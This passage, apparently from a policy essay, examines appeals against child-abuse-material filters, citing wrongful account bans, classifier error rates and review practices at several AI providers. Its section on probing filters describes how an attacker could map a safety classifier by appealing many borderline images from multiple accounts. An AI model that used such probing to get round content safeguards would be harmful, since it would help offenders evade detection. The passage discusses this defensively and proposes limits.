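A case that Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in August 2022 shows how such an appeal can fail. In February 2021, a nurse asked a father in San Francisco, whom Hill called Mark, for pictures of a swelling on his toddler's genitals before a video consultation. Mark took the pictures, the doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the child recovered. But Mark's phone had backed up the pictures to Google, whose system flagged them. Two days later, Google disabled his account, which he used for his email, contacts, family photographs and phone number.

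Mark used Google's form to request a review and explained the infection. Google refused within days and gave no reason. The police investigated him and concluded that no crime had occurred. He appealed again with the police report, but Google still refused to restore the account.

Human review didn't help Mark. Google's staff had looked at the pictures, and the company's head of child safety told Hill that they had seen no rash or redness. Google had also found a video in the account that it considered problematic. The police report was strong evidence that Mark's explanation was true, but it did not prove that Google had misapplied its own rules, which can be stricter than the criminal law. Mark could hardly answer objections that Google never told him about. A doctor's confirmation would have been better evidence than another look at the pictures, since the question was why he had taken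 them.

Advice to alter the image is inappropriate here, though it may be harmless for a swimwear photograph. If the picture does show abuse, editing it does not undo the abuse or the crime, and would help the offender avoid detection. If the picture is innocent, editing it will not withdraw a report the provider has already made, and may look like an attempt to hide something. An investigator also needs the unaltered picture and the messages around it to clear a parent.

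Written text can lead to the same accusation. In *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, a writer of adult romance reports losing a ChatGPT account over suspected child abuse material, although all the characters in sexual scenes were at least 22. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a developer suspects that OpenAI's filter reacted to instructions telling a moderation bot to delete sexual content involving children. Nobody has verified either report, but the developer's explanation is plausible because a rule against such content has to describe it. Constantin reports a case with a different cause, in which hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Identity documents and a complaint to a regulator did not get the accounts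 back, and Meta acted only after The New York Times intervened.

Some companies have staff review flagged material before it leads to the most serious consequences. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* states that staff review everything its systems flag as possible child abuse material and report what they confirm to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main American reporting line. Runway made 516 reports in 2025. Anthropic made 15,079 in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Matching seldom flags an innocent picture, so a case like Mark's is much more likely to be among the 2,018 reports from the classifier.

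OpenAI released a classifier of this second kind on 16 November 2026, free to organisations it vets, with a model card on its performance (OpenAI, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that on images uploaded by its users, the classifier would flag 48% fewer pictures than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Nearly all the flags removed would therefore be errors, so false flags would fall by about 48% or more. For example, if 30 of every 100 flags from the existing tool were correct, false flags would fall from 70 to about 22.

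Many flags are still wrong or uncertain. At fal, a company that hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. The other 28% were not necessarily all innocent, because reviewers may have been unable to judge someone's age or may have recognised a known image. At invideo, one flagged case in four led to a ban. On that evidence, a company that banned everyone the classifier flagged would have closed about four times as many accounts as its own staff thought right.

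OpenAI gives an organisation access only if it has a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes a free review tool that does both. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells developers to include human review and recommends it for high-confidence or high-severity flags, with tools that limit reviewers' exposure to the images. The need to limit exposure restricts how many appeals a company can reasonably offer, since another person may have to look at images of child abuse for each new review.

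OpenAI has also introduced a milder first response in ChatGPT. When someone appears to be looking for abusive material, ChatGPT shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. An innocent user loses a day of access, which is far better than what happened to Mark. An appeal with a target of ten business days is too slow to prevent that loss, but it still matters if it removes the first violation from the user's record.

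Some blocks come with even less explanation. Google runs its own classifier on images that customers send to Claude through its cloud platform. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that a blocked request returns the code for prohibited content, under a status that normally means success. The document describes no way to contest the result. A hospital that sends a batch of clinical photographs might see only that the request failed.

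Appeals also don't help with abusive content that a filter misses. Rodriguez and colleagues report that OpenAI's classifier caught about 61% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 85% to 90% for other racial groups. Offenders won't appeal when a filter lets their images through, so a company that relied on appeals to find its mistakes would never notice that gap. OpenAI found it by testing the classifier on labelled images from past cases. It deserves credit for publishing the result, since other developers of such classifiers do not publish theirs.

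### Could people use appeals to probe a filter?

An appeal gives a second verdict on the same content, and a good reviewer's verdict is more informative than a classifier's. An attacker could therefore submit many borderline pictures, appeal every block and use the answers to work out the rules. A reviewer who explained exactly what had set off the filter would help the attacker even more. Attackers can also appeal in the hope that a tired reviewer will make a mistake.

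Mapping a filter through appeals is slow. A classifier answers in seconds, while someone who waits ten business days for each appeal decision gets about 26 a year. Someone could get answers faster by appealing from many accounts at once. Anthropic requires people to log in to the banned account before they can open its appeal form, which stops them from appealing on behalf of strangers and ties each appeal to a record of what the account did. This does little to limit someone who can create accounts cheaply, and a company that bans 11.4 million accounts in six months evidently has to deal with many such people.

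Asking everyone who appeals for proof of identity, as providers do for verified access, would have made Mark give more personal data to the company that had just reported him. It seems more sensible to accept a first appeal from any account in good standing, and to ask for proof only from people who appeal often and usually lose. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. Counting only unfounded complaints protects the retailer, who may need to appeal with every new collection and win each time.

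Delay hurts honest users more than the other two limits do. It barely hinders an attacker who has fifty other pictures to try, but a business may lose a season's sales. A provider can discourage probing with less harm by answering first appeals quickly and delaying only those that follow repeated failures. It can also tell users which rule their content broke without revealing which feature triggered the classifier.

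Repeated appeals over the same image need a stricter limit. In the earlier comparison of advice and review, hypothetical reviewers released 98% of harmless images and 5% of prohibited ones. Suppose everyone they refused could appeal again, to reviewers who made mistakes at the same rates but on different images. The second round would release about 196 more harmless images and 45 more prohibited ones. The first round was worthwhile as long as releasing a prohibited image did less than about 206 times the damage of blocking a harmless one, but the second would be worthwhile only if it did less than about 4.3 times the damage.

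This partly justifies OpenAI's refusal to consider further appeals, but a complete ban goes too far. A second appeal that brings new evidence is more than another chance at a lucky outcome. If providers reviewed such appeals and rejected those that only repeated the first, an attacker would gain little from trying again, while someone in Mark's position could have a different reviewer consider a police report.
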